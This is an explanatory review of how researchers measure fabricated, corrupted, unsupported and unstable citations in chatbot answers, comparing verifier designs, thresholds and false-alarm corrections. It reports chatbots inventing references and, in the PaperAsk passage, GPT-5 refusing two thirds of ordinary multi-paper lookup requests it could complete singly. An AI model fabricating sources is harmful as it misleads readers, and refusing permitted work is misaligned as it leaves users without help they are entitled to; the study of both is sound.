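# Metrics for citation consistency and factual reliability in chatbots

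## Citations in chatbot answers and the ways they fail

A chatbot is a program that answers written questions in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Many of their answers contain citations, which are pointers to sources, such as bibliographic references, web links, or DOIs (the permanent identifiers that publishers give papers). Citations let a reader check an answer, but only if the source exists and supports the answer's claims. Researchers have spent several years measuring how often citations meet both conditions, but they have not settled on one method. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on text that comes with evidence and found 300 evaluation metrics.

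### Recall and retrieval

A chatbot can produce a citation by recall or by retrieval. In recall, the model relies on what it learned in training and generates the reference piece by piece, each piece likely to follow the last, without looking the work up. This tends to go well for famous papers, whose titles and authors appear together many times in the training text. For an obscure paper, the likely continuation can combine a real researcher in the field, a journal that publishes on the subject, and a made-up title. *GhostCite* (2026), which tested 13 models, is consistent with this explanation. Well-known titles recurred across runs, while fabrication was more common among less prominent works.

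In retrieval, the system brings in outside text while answering. Schreieder and colleagues found 126 papers on this approach and sorted them by when the evidence arrives. In 58%, the search comes first and the model writes from the results. In 18%, the model writes first and the system then looks for sources to attach to its claims, so those sources played no part in producing the claims they appear to support. In another 4%, the model decides mid-answer when to search, and in the remaining 20%, the user supplies the documents and there is no search. These are shares of research papers, so they are weak evidence of which design is most common in products.

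Chatbots still give made-up links when they use retrieval, even though the search results contain real addresses. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links in answers from ten systems, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. They counted a dead link as hallucinated if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had never saved a copy. By this measure, between 3% and 13% of all links were hallucinated, depending on the system.

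Dead links can also help show where a citation came from. For four of OpenAI's models, none of the dead links had an archived copy, which suggests that the models made up those addresses. For OpenAI's deep research agent, which searches in many steps before writing a long report, 65% of the dead links had once worked, as one would expect from a real search over a slightly outdated index. The archive has gaps, so a real page can look invented and the percentages are approximate, but gaps alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference between systems.

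### Turns, runs and changing answers

A turn is one user message and the reply to it. A run is one fresh attempt at a prompt or a whole conversation, made in a clean session with no memory of earlier attempts. Citations can change between turns and between runs. Some change between turns is expected because the model has more text to process, but answers often differ between runs even though the prompt is identical.

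Much of the reason is how the software picks words. At each step, the model scores every token (a word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which four candidates have probabilities of about 0.64, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.02. Always taking the top candidate would give the same choice every time, but a random draw will pick a different one in more than a third of runs. The model adds the chosen token to the text and continues from there, so a small early difference can grow. For example, an answer that begins "Several trials" may end up citing different works from one that begins "A 2019 trial".

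A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 in the same example raises the top candidate's probability to about 0.87, and at zero the software always takes the top token. Even then the text can vary. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. If two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference is enough to swap them. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that at temperature zero GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave different output roughly a quarter of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, varied less than a tenth of the time. Hydari and Iqbal add that answers can also vary at any temperature because live web pages change and the company that runs the service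 may update the model.

### The list of failures

Suppose a user asks for research on night shifts and memory, and two relevant papers exist: Okafor and Lind's *Night Work and Recall in Nurses* (2019) and Brandt's *Memory After Rotating Shifts* (2021). Both are fictional, like everything else in the examples below.

| Failure | Invented example | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| The work does not exist | The chatbot cites "Marsh and Oyelaran (2020), *Night Shifts and Forgetting*", which nobody wrote. | Fabrication rate: the share of citations that a given checking procedure cannot match to a real work |
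| The details are wrong (a corrupted citation) | The chatbot cites Okafor and Lind's paper but dates it 2016 and gives another paper's DOI. | Share of citations to real works that contain errors |
| The work is real but does not say what the answer claims (a support failure) | The chatbot cites Okafor and Lind for the claim that naps restore memory. Their paper never mentions naps. | Share of citations that a judge, either a person or a language model, finds unsupported |
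| The citation changes at a later turn (citation drift) | The user asks for a simpler version, and Brandt replaces Okafor and Lind. | Turn stability and drift entropy |
| The citation differs between runs (run-to-run variation) | On Monday the question brings up Okafor and Lind. On Tuesday, in a clean session, it brings up only Brandt. | Jaccard similarity, a measure of overlap between two sets, applied to the citations from two runs |
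| There is no citation | The user asks for sources and gets three paragraphs without any. | Willingness to cite |

A checker can find a fabricated, corrupted or unsupported citation in a single answer, but has to compare two answers to find drift or run-to-run variation. Drift and variation are not necessarily mistakes. In the table's examples, the user gets a real, relevant paper both times. A chatbot can also be perfectly stable and wrong, if it repeats the same invented paper at every turn. *Citation Drift* (Seetha Ram, 2025), which introduced drift entropy and willingness to cite as metrics, makes a similar point about willingness to cite. That metric records only whether the model complied with a request for sources, so a model could cite every time and still fabricate 90% of what it cites.

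A missing citation is harder to judge, because declining to cite (abstention) is sometimes correct. *PaperAsk* (2025) asked chatbots to find several named papers at once and return the reference for each. GPT-5 refused in 66% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash always returned as many references as requested, but at ten papers per request, 35% of its responses contained fabricated identifiers that pointed to different papers. GPT-5 looks better on fabrication and Gemini on willingness to cite, but neither completed the task. The papers were easy to find, and GPT-5 succeeded with the same ones when asked for them one at a time.

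In systems that search, different kinds of citation failure don't seem to occur together often enough for one metric to stand in for the rest. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) examined 761,495 citations from such systems along three dimensions, including whether the answer was faithful to its source. On that dimension, 30.6% of citations failed, most of them because the source gave no support at all. Only 0.42% of citations failed on all three dimensions, and testing just one would have missed most of the bad citations.

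### The first measurements

The best-known early figures come from Walters and Wilder (2023), *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*. In April 2023 they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short papers like those first-year university students hand in, on topics from Stonehenge to Brexit, then searched for all 636 cited works in Google Scholar, library catalogues, publishers' sites and elsewhere. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Among the citations to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had a substantive error, most often in the year or in the volume, issue or page numbers. Overall, only about 26% of GPT-3.5's citations and 62% of GPT-4's were both real and free of substantive errors.

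Walters and Wilder also collected six earlier studies of ChatGPT, most of them in medicine. Fabrication rates mostly fell between 47% and 69%, with extremes of 17% and 94%. The 94% figure is based on only 18 citations.

All of these figures describe old models and should not be used to describe current chatbots. Some recent results are far better. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026), a test on medical questions, found errors in the details of 3.0% of the 7,676 citations that it matched to studies. It found only 23 citations that led to no real publication, all from Claude. But not all recent results are good. In *GhostCite*, the share of citations that were fabricated ranged from 14% to 95% across 13 models.

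Some of the spread comes from differing definitions. Walters and Wilder counted a work as real if both title and authors matched or nearly matched. Chelli and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, counted a paper as hallucinated if any two of title, first author and year were wrong. They reported rates of 39.6% for GPT-3.5, 28.6% for GPT-4 and 91.4% for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. A citation with the right author, a slightly garbled title and the wrong year would pass as real (with errors) in the first study but could well count as hallucinated in the second.

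Newer work also groups partly fabricated citations with total fabrications. Ansari's *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) describes 100 fabricated citations in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), only 66% of them were total fabrications.

### How many reach print

Those experiments measured chatbot output before anyone had checked it. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how many hallucinated citations end up in papers. They audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. They estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone.

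People miscited sources long before chatbots, so a reference that matches nothing might contain a typing error or point to a book that no database lists. Zhao and colleagues first tried to rule out as many such cases as they could. Their software compared each title with two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of references. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works and corrected titles that the software had misread, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. A final search in Google Scholar found matches for some of the rest.

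Zhao and colleagues tracked the share of unmatched references over time. It held roughly steady until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and then climbed, most steeply from mid-2024. They treated the earlier, steady share as the ordinary rate of human and software error, and counted only the excess above it as hallucination. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The total for the year assumes that these trends continued through December.

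This method estimates a total for the whole population of references and cannot show whether a machine invented any particular one. It also assumes that ordinary errors would have stayed at their old level, which seems reasonable. Some independent evidence also points to chatbots, as arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of machine writing also have more excess references (a correlation of 0.44). Other errors make the estimate too low. The Google Scholar step accepted a title if several papers had cited it, so a fabricated reference that authors copy from one another would pass as real.

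The percentages below 2% are not directly comparable with the 55% from 2023 because they have different denominators. A published reference list mixes works that the authors found themselves with works that a chatbot suggested, and careful authors delete some of the fakes. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit in *The Lancet* that counted papers instead of references. The audit found that one in 277 biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

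Peer review catches few hallucinated citations. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated citations remained in the published versions. Three to five reviewers read each of the 53 NeurIPS papers examined in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, and none noticed a reference that listed its author as "Firstname Lastname".

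The count of 146,932 is probably too low, since the audit checked only titles. A citation with a real title but the wrong authors or year would generally pass, as would any citation of a real paper that does not support the claim attributed to it. Zhao and colleagues consider this last problem more common and much harder to detect.

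## Checking whether a cited work exists

Walters and Wilder looked up a few hundred citations by hand. Newer studies check tens or hundreds of thousands, so they rely on a verifier, a procedure that searches databases for each citation to determine whether the work exists. The verifier's design can affect the measured fabrication rate as much as the chatbot does. In one study, changing one cut-off lowered GPT-4o-mini's measured rate from 45.3% to 16.7% on the same citations.

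### From answer to verdict

Most verifiers follow the same five steps. They extract the citations from the answer, split each one into fields such as title, authors and year, search databases for candidates, score how closely the best candidate matches, and compare that score with a threshold. CiteVerifier, the tool behind *GhostCite*, follows these steps, as does the pipeline that Naser (2026) applied to 69,557 citations from ten models in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*. The two tools implement nearly every step differently.

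*GhostCite* asked models for citations in a fixed machine-readable format, which makes them easy to extract. However, about 9% of responses, and more than half of those from one ByteDance model, broke the format and were left out of the fabrication rates. Naser let the models write ordinary reference lists and used pattern-matching rules to pick out strings that looked like references. Such rules can miss a reference, which leaves it out of the count, or cut one in the wrong place, which can make a real work look like a fabrication.

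Naser searched CrossRef (a registry of DOIs), OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. CiteVerifier first checks a store of references it has already confirmed, then DBLP (a computer science bibliography) and Google Scholar, then the open web. If none of these has a match, a language model extracts the fields again from the raw text, in case the first attempt garbled them, and the search starts over. The extra stages help make up for gaps in any one database.

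CiteVerifier scores only titles. It uses edit distance, the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one title into the other. It divides this by the length of the longer title and subtracts the result from 1 to get a similarity between 0 and 1, with a threshold of 0.9. Naser used a 100-point scale with a weight of 0.6 for the title, 0.2 for the authors and 0.2 for the year. Naser calculated title similarity as the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. A score of 80 or more makes a citation "confirmed" and 65 to 79 makes it "probable". For the headline rates, Naser counted everything below 80 as fabricated.

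*Night Work and Recall in Nurses* (2019), a fictional paper by Okafor and Lind, shows how the two methods can give different results. The scores below assume that the databases list the paper and that authors and year each get full points or none.

| What the chatbot cites | CiteVerifier | Naser's scale |
|---|---|---|
| *Night Work and Memory in Nurses*, right authors and year | 0.84, fabricated | 83, confirmed |
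| *Night Shifts and Memory in Nurses*, right authors and year | 0.67, fabricated | 70, probable |
| Right title and year, wrong authors | 1.00, real | 80, confirmed |
| Right title, wrong authors and year | 1.00, real | 60, fabricated |

Neither method is stricter in every case. CiteVerifier rejects a citation for one wrong word in a short title but accepts a completely wrong author list. Naser's scale allows both errors, as long as the year is right when the authors are wrong.

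*GhostCite* defends the 0.9 threshold with two figures. Only 0.4% of citations in published papers scored 0.9 or lower, compared with 50.3% of citations from chatbots. The first figure is useful because it shows that real references rarely fail. The second is the study's overall fabrication rate, so it can't show that the threshold is in the right place. A hand check of 800 chatbot citations provides better evidence. All 400 that CiteVerifier accepted were real, and 392 of the 400 it rejected were invalid.

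### Moving the threshold

Naser recalculated every model's rate with the cut-off at 65 instead of 80, so that "probable" matches also counted as real. The next subsection explains the correction used in the last column of this table.

| Model | Fabricated, cut-off 80 (rank) | Fabricated, cut-off 65 (rank) | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% (1) | 9.3% (1) | 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% (2) | 17.8% (5) | 16% |
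| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% (3) | 14.0% (3) | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% (4) | 11.8% (2) | 12% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% (5) | 16.7% (4) | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% (6) | 23.8% (10) | 22% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% (7) | 18.1% (7) | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% (8) | 19.2% (8) | 19% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% (9) | 18.0% (6) | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% (10) | 22.8% (9) | 22% |

Lowering the cut-off reduces every rate, but by very different amounts. Kimi K2.5 drops from sixth place to last because only 23% of its citations score between 65 and 79, compared with 29% to 34% for the models around it, whose rates therefore fall more. Only 5% of GPT-5-nano's citations are in that range, and three models overtake it.

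The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.758, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Naser writes that the top three and bottom two models do not change, but in the table GPT-5-nano leaves the top three and Llama 4 Scout climbs from ninth to sixth. Recomputing the correlation from the table's ranks also gives 0.758, so the mistake is probably in the text.

### Correcting the count

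Neither cut-off gives the true rate, but one can estimate it by checking a sample from each score group and applying each sample's result to its whole group. Naser drew 75 citations from each of the three groups and had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, search the web for them. The model judged that all 75 confirmed citations were real, as were 71 of the 75 probable ones and 8 of the 75 that scored below 65.

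GPT-4o-mini produced 7,824 citations. Of these, 4,282 scored 80 or more, 2,237 scored 65 to 79, and 1,305 scored lower. If the sample is representative, 4 in 75 of the middle group and 67 in 75 of the lowest group are fabricated:

(2,237 × 4/75 + 1,305 × 67/75) ÷ 7,824 ≈ 16%

That is close to the result at the lower cut-off and about a third of the headline figure. With samples this small, chance alone could move the estimate by about two percentage points either way.

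A bigger worry is that the sample pooled all ten models. If GPT-4o-mini's "probable" citations are real less often than other models' are, 16% is too low, and the pooled sample can't show this. The judge was also a language model, and its mistakes carry over into the correction. Still, the headline rates look far too high for most models. The same arithmetic narrows the range across models from 11–57% to 8–22% and leaves Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 practically tied.

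Zhao and colleagues could subtract a baseline from before ChatGPT. Chatbot output has no such baseline, so a study of chatbots has to check a sample, ideally one for each model.

### What the unmatched citations are

Naser also sorted the 29,028 citations that scored below 80 by how closely they resembled a real work.

| Best score | Naser's description | Share of unmatched citations |
|---|---|---|
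| 65–79 | Probably real | 58.3% |
| 50–64 | Near miss: a corrupted version of a real title | 31% |
| 30–49 | Distant resemblance to a real work | 4.7% |
| Below 30 | Outright invention | 6.0% |

Outright inventions therefore make up only about 2.5% of all the citations in the study. Naser concludes that the models mostly distort real references instead of inventing new ones. The two GPT-5 models are exceptions. Distant resemblances account for 37% of GPT-5-mini's unmatched citations and 29% of GPT-5-nano's, compared with 1% to 3% for nearly every other model.

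The scores can't fully support that conclusion, because matching authors and year earn 40 points by themselves. Suppose a chatbot credits Okafor and Lind with *Sleep Loss and Anxiety in Nurses* (2019), which they never wrote. This title and their real one share three of their nine distinct words ("and", "in" and "nurses"), which adds 20 points. The citation then scores 60 and counts as a near miss. Some of the 31% could be fabrications like this.

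### Errors in the details

Labelling each citation only as real or fabricated also misses corrupted citations, so a study has to score each field separately to find them. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) did this for orthopaedics in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*. They turned 70 recommendations from American clinical guidelines into questions, and five medical students each asked ChatGPT-5 all 70 with web search available. The 350 responses contained 2,736 references. The students compared seven fields of each reference with its record in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers.

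| Field | References with an error |
|---|---|
| PubMed identifier | 37.28% |
| Title | 30.70% |
| Pages | 27.49% |
| Volume | 25.58% |
| Journal | 18.90% |
| Authors | 16.23% |
| Year | 7.24% |

Only 7.13% of the references were fabricated, but just 49.34% were correct in all seven fields, and only 8% of the responses had every reference fully correct. The last figure is low partly because the typical response had eight references, and an error in any of them disqualified the whole response. If errors were independent across references, though, only about 0.4% of responses with eight references would have been fully correct. Errors are therefore probably concentrated in some responses, while others have very few. They also cluster within references, since those with the wrong journal tended to have the wrong volume and page numbers too.

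These percentages depend on strict definitions. Any discrepancy counted as an error, so a typo in a title counted the same as a completely different title. A real study counted as fabricated if PubMed did not index it. One student graded each response, and nobody double-checked the grading.

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* used a finer set of labels. It gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, the title and at least the first author of 931 real papers and asked for a full reference in BibTeX, a standard format. It labelled each of nine fields as correct, missing, partially correct, substituted (taken from another real work), fabricated or not applicable. Of the applicable fields, 83.6% were correct, but only 50.9% of references were correct in every field. Missing fields were the most common error, at 10.1%, while 1.8% of fields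 were fabricated. The task was much easier than the orthopaedic one because the models were told which paper to look for.

Each field needs its own definition of "correct". The BibTeX study counted an author list as correct if the first author's surname matched, and 90.7% of the lists passed. When every surname had to match, 79.6% passed. About a quarter of the lists that passed the first test but failed the second had only formatting differences, such as a differently encoded accent.

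Aljamaan and Malki (2024) made an early attempt at a single overall metric, the Reference Hallucination Score, which combines six bibliographic items with the reference's relevance to the prompt's keywords. Higher scores are worse. They gave six chatbots the same ten medical prompts and asked for ten references each time. ChatGPT 3.5 and Bing each scored 11, Perplexity scored 7, and the research assistants Elicit and SciSpace each scored 1. Bard had no score because it produced no references.

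This composite combines failures that need different remedies. Relevance was the most common problem, affecting 61.6% of references, while title errors were the least common at 33.8%. A chatbot that cites real but irrelevant papers could get the same score as one that cites relevant papers with garbled details, even though the first leaves the user needing a better search and the second only needs its details corrected.

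### Language models as validators

Asking a language model whether a reference is real would be simpler than building a verifier, but this approach did poorly in *GhostCite*'s test. Thirteen models with web search judged 100 references from published papers, one at a time. Half the references were valid and half were invalid. Average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Baidu's ERNIE did best at 56%, but only by rejecting nearly every reference, including 44 of the 50 valid ones.

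A score below chance suggests that the test was unusual. The references came from a pool that the team had checked by hand, and most of the valid ones were in that pool because CiteVerifier had failed to find them, so the valid half of the test may have been exceptionally hard. The search function also ran through a third-party service, and *GhostCite* cautions that this may not have activated the companies' full search tools.

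Newer results are much better. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) is a test of 2,526 references with 14 types of error, from invented DOIs to titles with one word changed. From memory alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 16% of the valid ones. Its accuracy would be about 88% on an even mix of valid and bad references.

Better models explain only part of the improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick scored 32% and 35% in *GhostCite*, but their results in *HALLMARK* work out to about 71% and 73% on an even mix of valid and bad references. Most of *HALLMARK*'s bad references are real ones that software or a language model altered, and its valid ones come mainly from five leading machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The models may well have seen those papers in training. Models have more trouble with valid papers published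 after their training. GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41% to 76% on references from 2024 and 2025.

Giving a model access to databases does not always make it better at checking references. With up to five lookups per reference, GPT-5.1 caught 97% of bad references, up from 84% without lookups, but it also flagged 48% of valid ones. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although individual databases routinely lack real papers.

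### False alarms

Whether a false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on how many of the references are invalid. In chatbot output, 98% of the citations CiteVerifier rejected were invalid. *GhostCite* then ran it on 2.2 million references from published papers, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking these and found that only 29.2% were invalid, while 51.4% were real papers and 19.4% were websites, code repositories and other sources outside the academic literature. CiteVerifier had wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand of the published references, but most of its flags were wrong because invalid references were even rarer.

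The general rule is a form of Bayes' theorem. If a share *p* of references is bad, and a checker catches a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the share of its flags that are right is

*pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table applies this to the rates Kim and colleagues measured. They consider 2% a realistic share of bad references in papers submitted to a conference, and 50% is close to the average for chatbots in *GhostCite*.

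| Checker | Bad references caught | Valid references flagged | Flags that are right if 2% are bad | Flags that are right if 50% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 11% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 10% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% | 56% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 97% | 48% | 4% | 67% |
| Rule-based tool, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 35% | 96% |

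The checker in the last row is a cascade, in which a program with fixed rules decides the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to the language model. Kim and colleagues developed that program alongside the test, so they treat the checker's result as an upper bound. Even at that level, about two in three of the checker's flags on a conference's submissions would be false.

False alarms also distort measured fabrication rates. If a chatbot never fabricated anything, a checker with Sonnet 4.6's error rates would still report that 16% of its citations were fabricated. When both error rates are known, one can work backwards from the share of citations flagged, *q*, to the true share:

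*p* = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*)

If such a checker flagged 30% of a chatbot's citations, the true rate would be about 18%. But *d* and *f* can change. Between May and September 2026, Claude Opus 4.7's false-alarm rate on the same test rose from 7% to 15%, with no change in the model's name. In a smaller trial, rewording the prompt shifted a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. A correction based on last spring's error rates, or on somebody else's prompt, could easily make the estimate worse.

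Open checking tools have the same weakness. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five of them on 104 references they had verified by hand, 33 of which were problematic. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. *CheckIfExist* (2026), which searches the same three databases as Naser, caught 31 and flagged 34 good ones. The most conservative tool, HalluCiteChecker, raised 20 false alarms and missed 15 problems. The sample is small and 26 of the problems came from one document, but false alarms this frequent are unlikely to be due to chance. Badalova and Mayr attribute them to errors in reading PDFs, incomplete metadata and gaps in the databases.

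One remedy is to give checkers a category for uncertain citations. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) presents CiteTracer, a tool whose middle category, "potential", covers nicknames, sources outside the academic literature and minor details that no public record can settle. CiteTracer searches past results, then any links in the citation, then eight scholarly sources and finally the web, stopping once the evidence shows that the reference is real. It compares each field by fixed rules first and sends only unresolved cases to language models. It correctly classified 97.1% of 2,450 test citations, most of which were real references the team had deliberately altered.

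CiteTracer also caught 97.1% of 957 fabricated citations from papers that two conferences had rejected for containing them. This second set has no valid references, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation, having tested its tool only on 100 known fabrications. It also reports that the tool's verdicts vary from run to run because a language model extracts the fields. Part of any measured difference between two runs of a chatbot could therefore come from such a verifier.

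### Letting the chatbot check itself

A chatbot can also run a verifier itself before the user sees the answer. Rao and colleagues gave models a small program that tests web links and looks up dead ones in the Wayback Machine. The program reduced the share of dead links from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smaller GPT-5-nano ran the same checks but kept proposing links that had already failed, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. The program could not determine whether 10% to 20% of links worked because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visitors, but most of a sample of these links opened in an ordinary browser.

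The BibTeX study did something similar for references. After each model wrote a reference, a program fetched the official record, and the model used it to revise the reference. The share of fully correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the revision introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct. Letting GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 call the program during the search worked less well and introduced errors into 4.8%. Neither method helped much when the model had found the wrong paper.

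## What raises or lowers the fabrication rate

A chatbot's fabrication rate depends heavily on the request, so it would not have a single rate even with a perfect verifier. In *GhostCite*, DeepSeek V3.1 had the lowest overall rate of 13 models, at 14.23%, but its rate was 2.6% in computer vision and 52.5% in the catch-all category "Other Computer Science".

### Topics

*GhostCite* covered 40 fields of computer science. Each prompt named a field and an example paper and asked for exactly 10, 20 or 30 related references. The team extracted 331,809 citations from the responses. Hunyuan-A13B, a Tencent model, had the highest overall fabrication rate, at 94.93%. The average rate across models ranged from 28.80% in computation and language to 80.19% in digital libraries. Claude Sonnet 4 had the third-lowest overall rate, at 21.84%, but it fabricated 97.2% of its citations on digital libraries.

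Some of the difference between fields may come from the example papers in the prompts. Grok 4 Fast fabricated every citation it gave on artificial intelligence, and hand checks showed that it had pieced most of them together from the example. In graphics, where the average fabrication rate was 32.50%, the real paper that models gave most often was the one on NeRF, a famous technique for reconstructing 3D scenes from photographs. In networking, where the average was 73.42%, it was a specialized paper on routing traffic through satellite networks. That is an odd paper for so many models to recall, so it may have been the example. If so, the networking prompts asked for work related to a much more obscure paper than the graphics prompts did.

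Naser asked about 101 topics in four fields, three times each. The fabrication rate was 26.6% in language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. These figures use the strict cut-off of 80, so they are probably too high, and the order of the fields is more informative than the percentages. Naser suggests that the order reflects the models' training data. AI researchers post most of their papers online for free, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals.

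Naser describes an experiment in which Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for references on different mental disorders. The model fabricated 6% of its citations on major depressive disorder and 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Familiarity is a likely explanation, since the model and the broad field stayed the same.

### Recent work

The fabrication rate is also higher for citations with more recent dates. In *GhostCite*, 27.61% of the citations dated 2000 were fabrications, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. The models came out between December 2024 and September 2025, so their training data included few papers from 2025, if any. But a model that invents a paper also invents its year, so although a recent date is a warning sign, the trend alone doesn't establish that asking for recent papers causes more fabrication.

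Naser asked ten models for the most important and influential papers on a topic (the "seminal" prompt) and, separately, for significant advances from 2020 to 2025 (the "recent" prompt). The fabrication rate was 55.0% for the seminal prompt and 74.1% for the recent one. Every model's rate was higher for recent work, by between 12 percentage points (GPT-5-mini) and 24 (Llama 4 Scout).

Both of those rates are well above the study's pooled rate of about 42%, and the paper does not explain why. The pooled figure is probably lower because it includes a different task, in which Naser gave the models a list of candidate papers to choose five from. Fabrication should be rare when the model only has to copy from a list. The 55.0% and 74.1% would then cover only citations from memory. The paper's statistics don't confirm this, because the reported effect size fits a test on all 69,557 citations. But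 if every citation had belonged to one of the two versions, the pooled rate could not be below 55.0%. The direction of the effect is still credible because it holds for every model, but the exact rates are doubtful.

### Models and settings

Newer models do not always fabricate less. In Naser's results, GPT-5-mini fabricated much less than the older GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated more than Claude Haiku 3.5. The gap between the two Haiku models is only about three percentage points after correcting for verifier errors, which could be noise. Larger models fabricated less than smaller ones from the same family in both available comparisons, Llama 4 Maverick against Scout and GPT-5-mini against GPT-5-nano. Models with published weights (the numbers that define a model) fabricated at nearly the same rate as closed models, 41.3% against 42.3%.

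*GhostCite* also ran its prompts with online search and step-by-step reasoning either both on or both off. The fabrication rate moved by less than one percentage point for nine of the 13 models. ERNIE's fell by about eight points, but GPT-5's rose from 42.54% to 58.97%. A working search engine should have made a much bigger difference, so the limits of the third-party search service probably affected this test too, which makes it weak evidence about search. Asking for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time had no consistent effect either.

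The newest model in *GhostCite* dates from September 2025, and Naser left out the largest models available, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus. The effects of topic and date are more likely to apply to today's chatbots than the fabrication rates are.

### How many citations the model gives

A fabrication rate covers only the citations a model gives, so it needs to be read alongside willingness to cite, which is how often a system gives any citation when asked. A model that gives only one famous paper has a fabrication rate of zero, however many papers the user wanted.

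Naser reports that the models gave no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that did not request any, and concludes that requests for citations cause fabrication. But the appendix shows that these supposedly neutral prompts told the models not to cite specific papers, authors or references, which weakens the conclusion. The models followed that instruction, so the result doesn't show how often they would cite if the prompt didn't mention citations.

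When the prompts did ask for citations, the models gave very different numbers of them. On identical prompts, GPT-5-mini gave 3,555 citations, of which 3,149 matched a real work. Llama 4 Scout gave 8,952, of which 4,531 matched. Scout found 1,382 more real works, but it also gave 4,015 more citations that matched nothing. Which result is better depends on how much harm a false citation does. Suppose a real citation is worth 1 point and a false one costs *c* points. The totals are then

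GPT-5-mini: 3,149 − 406*c*

Llama 4 Scout: 4,531 − 4,421*c*

Scout is better only if *c* is less than 1,382 ÷ 4,015, or about 0.34. A value that low might suit a researcher who looks up every reference anyway and loses a minute on each fake, but not someone who pastes the list straight into a report.

The break-even point also depends on the verifier. With the looser cut-off of 65, Scout has 7,342 real citations and 1,610 false ones, while GPT-5-mini has 3,224 and 331. Scout then scores higher unless the penalty for a false citation is more than about 3.2 times the credit for a real one.

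GPT-5-mini's rate of 11.4%, the lowest in the study, may be a poor measure of how well it cites from memory, because most of its citations may have come from supplied lists. Each model answered 606 prompts from memory, which asked for at least eight papers each. Judging by the total number of responses, it also answered 606 prompts with a supplied list, which asked for five. A model that gave exactly eight and five papers would produce 7,878 citations. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Mistral Small 3 all came within 2% of that total, but GPT-5-mini gave less than half as many. If it chose five papers from each list, as instructed, those would make up 3,030 of its 3,555 citations.

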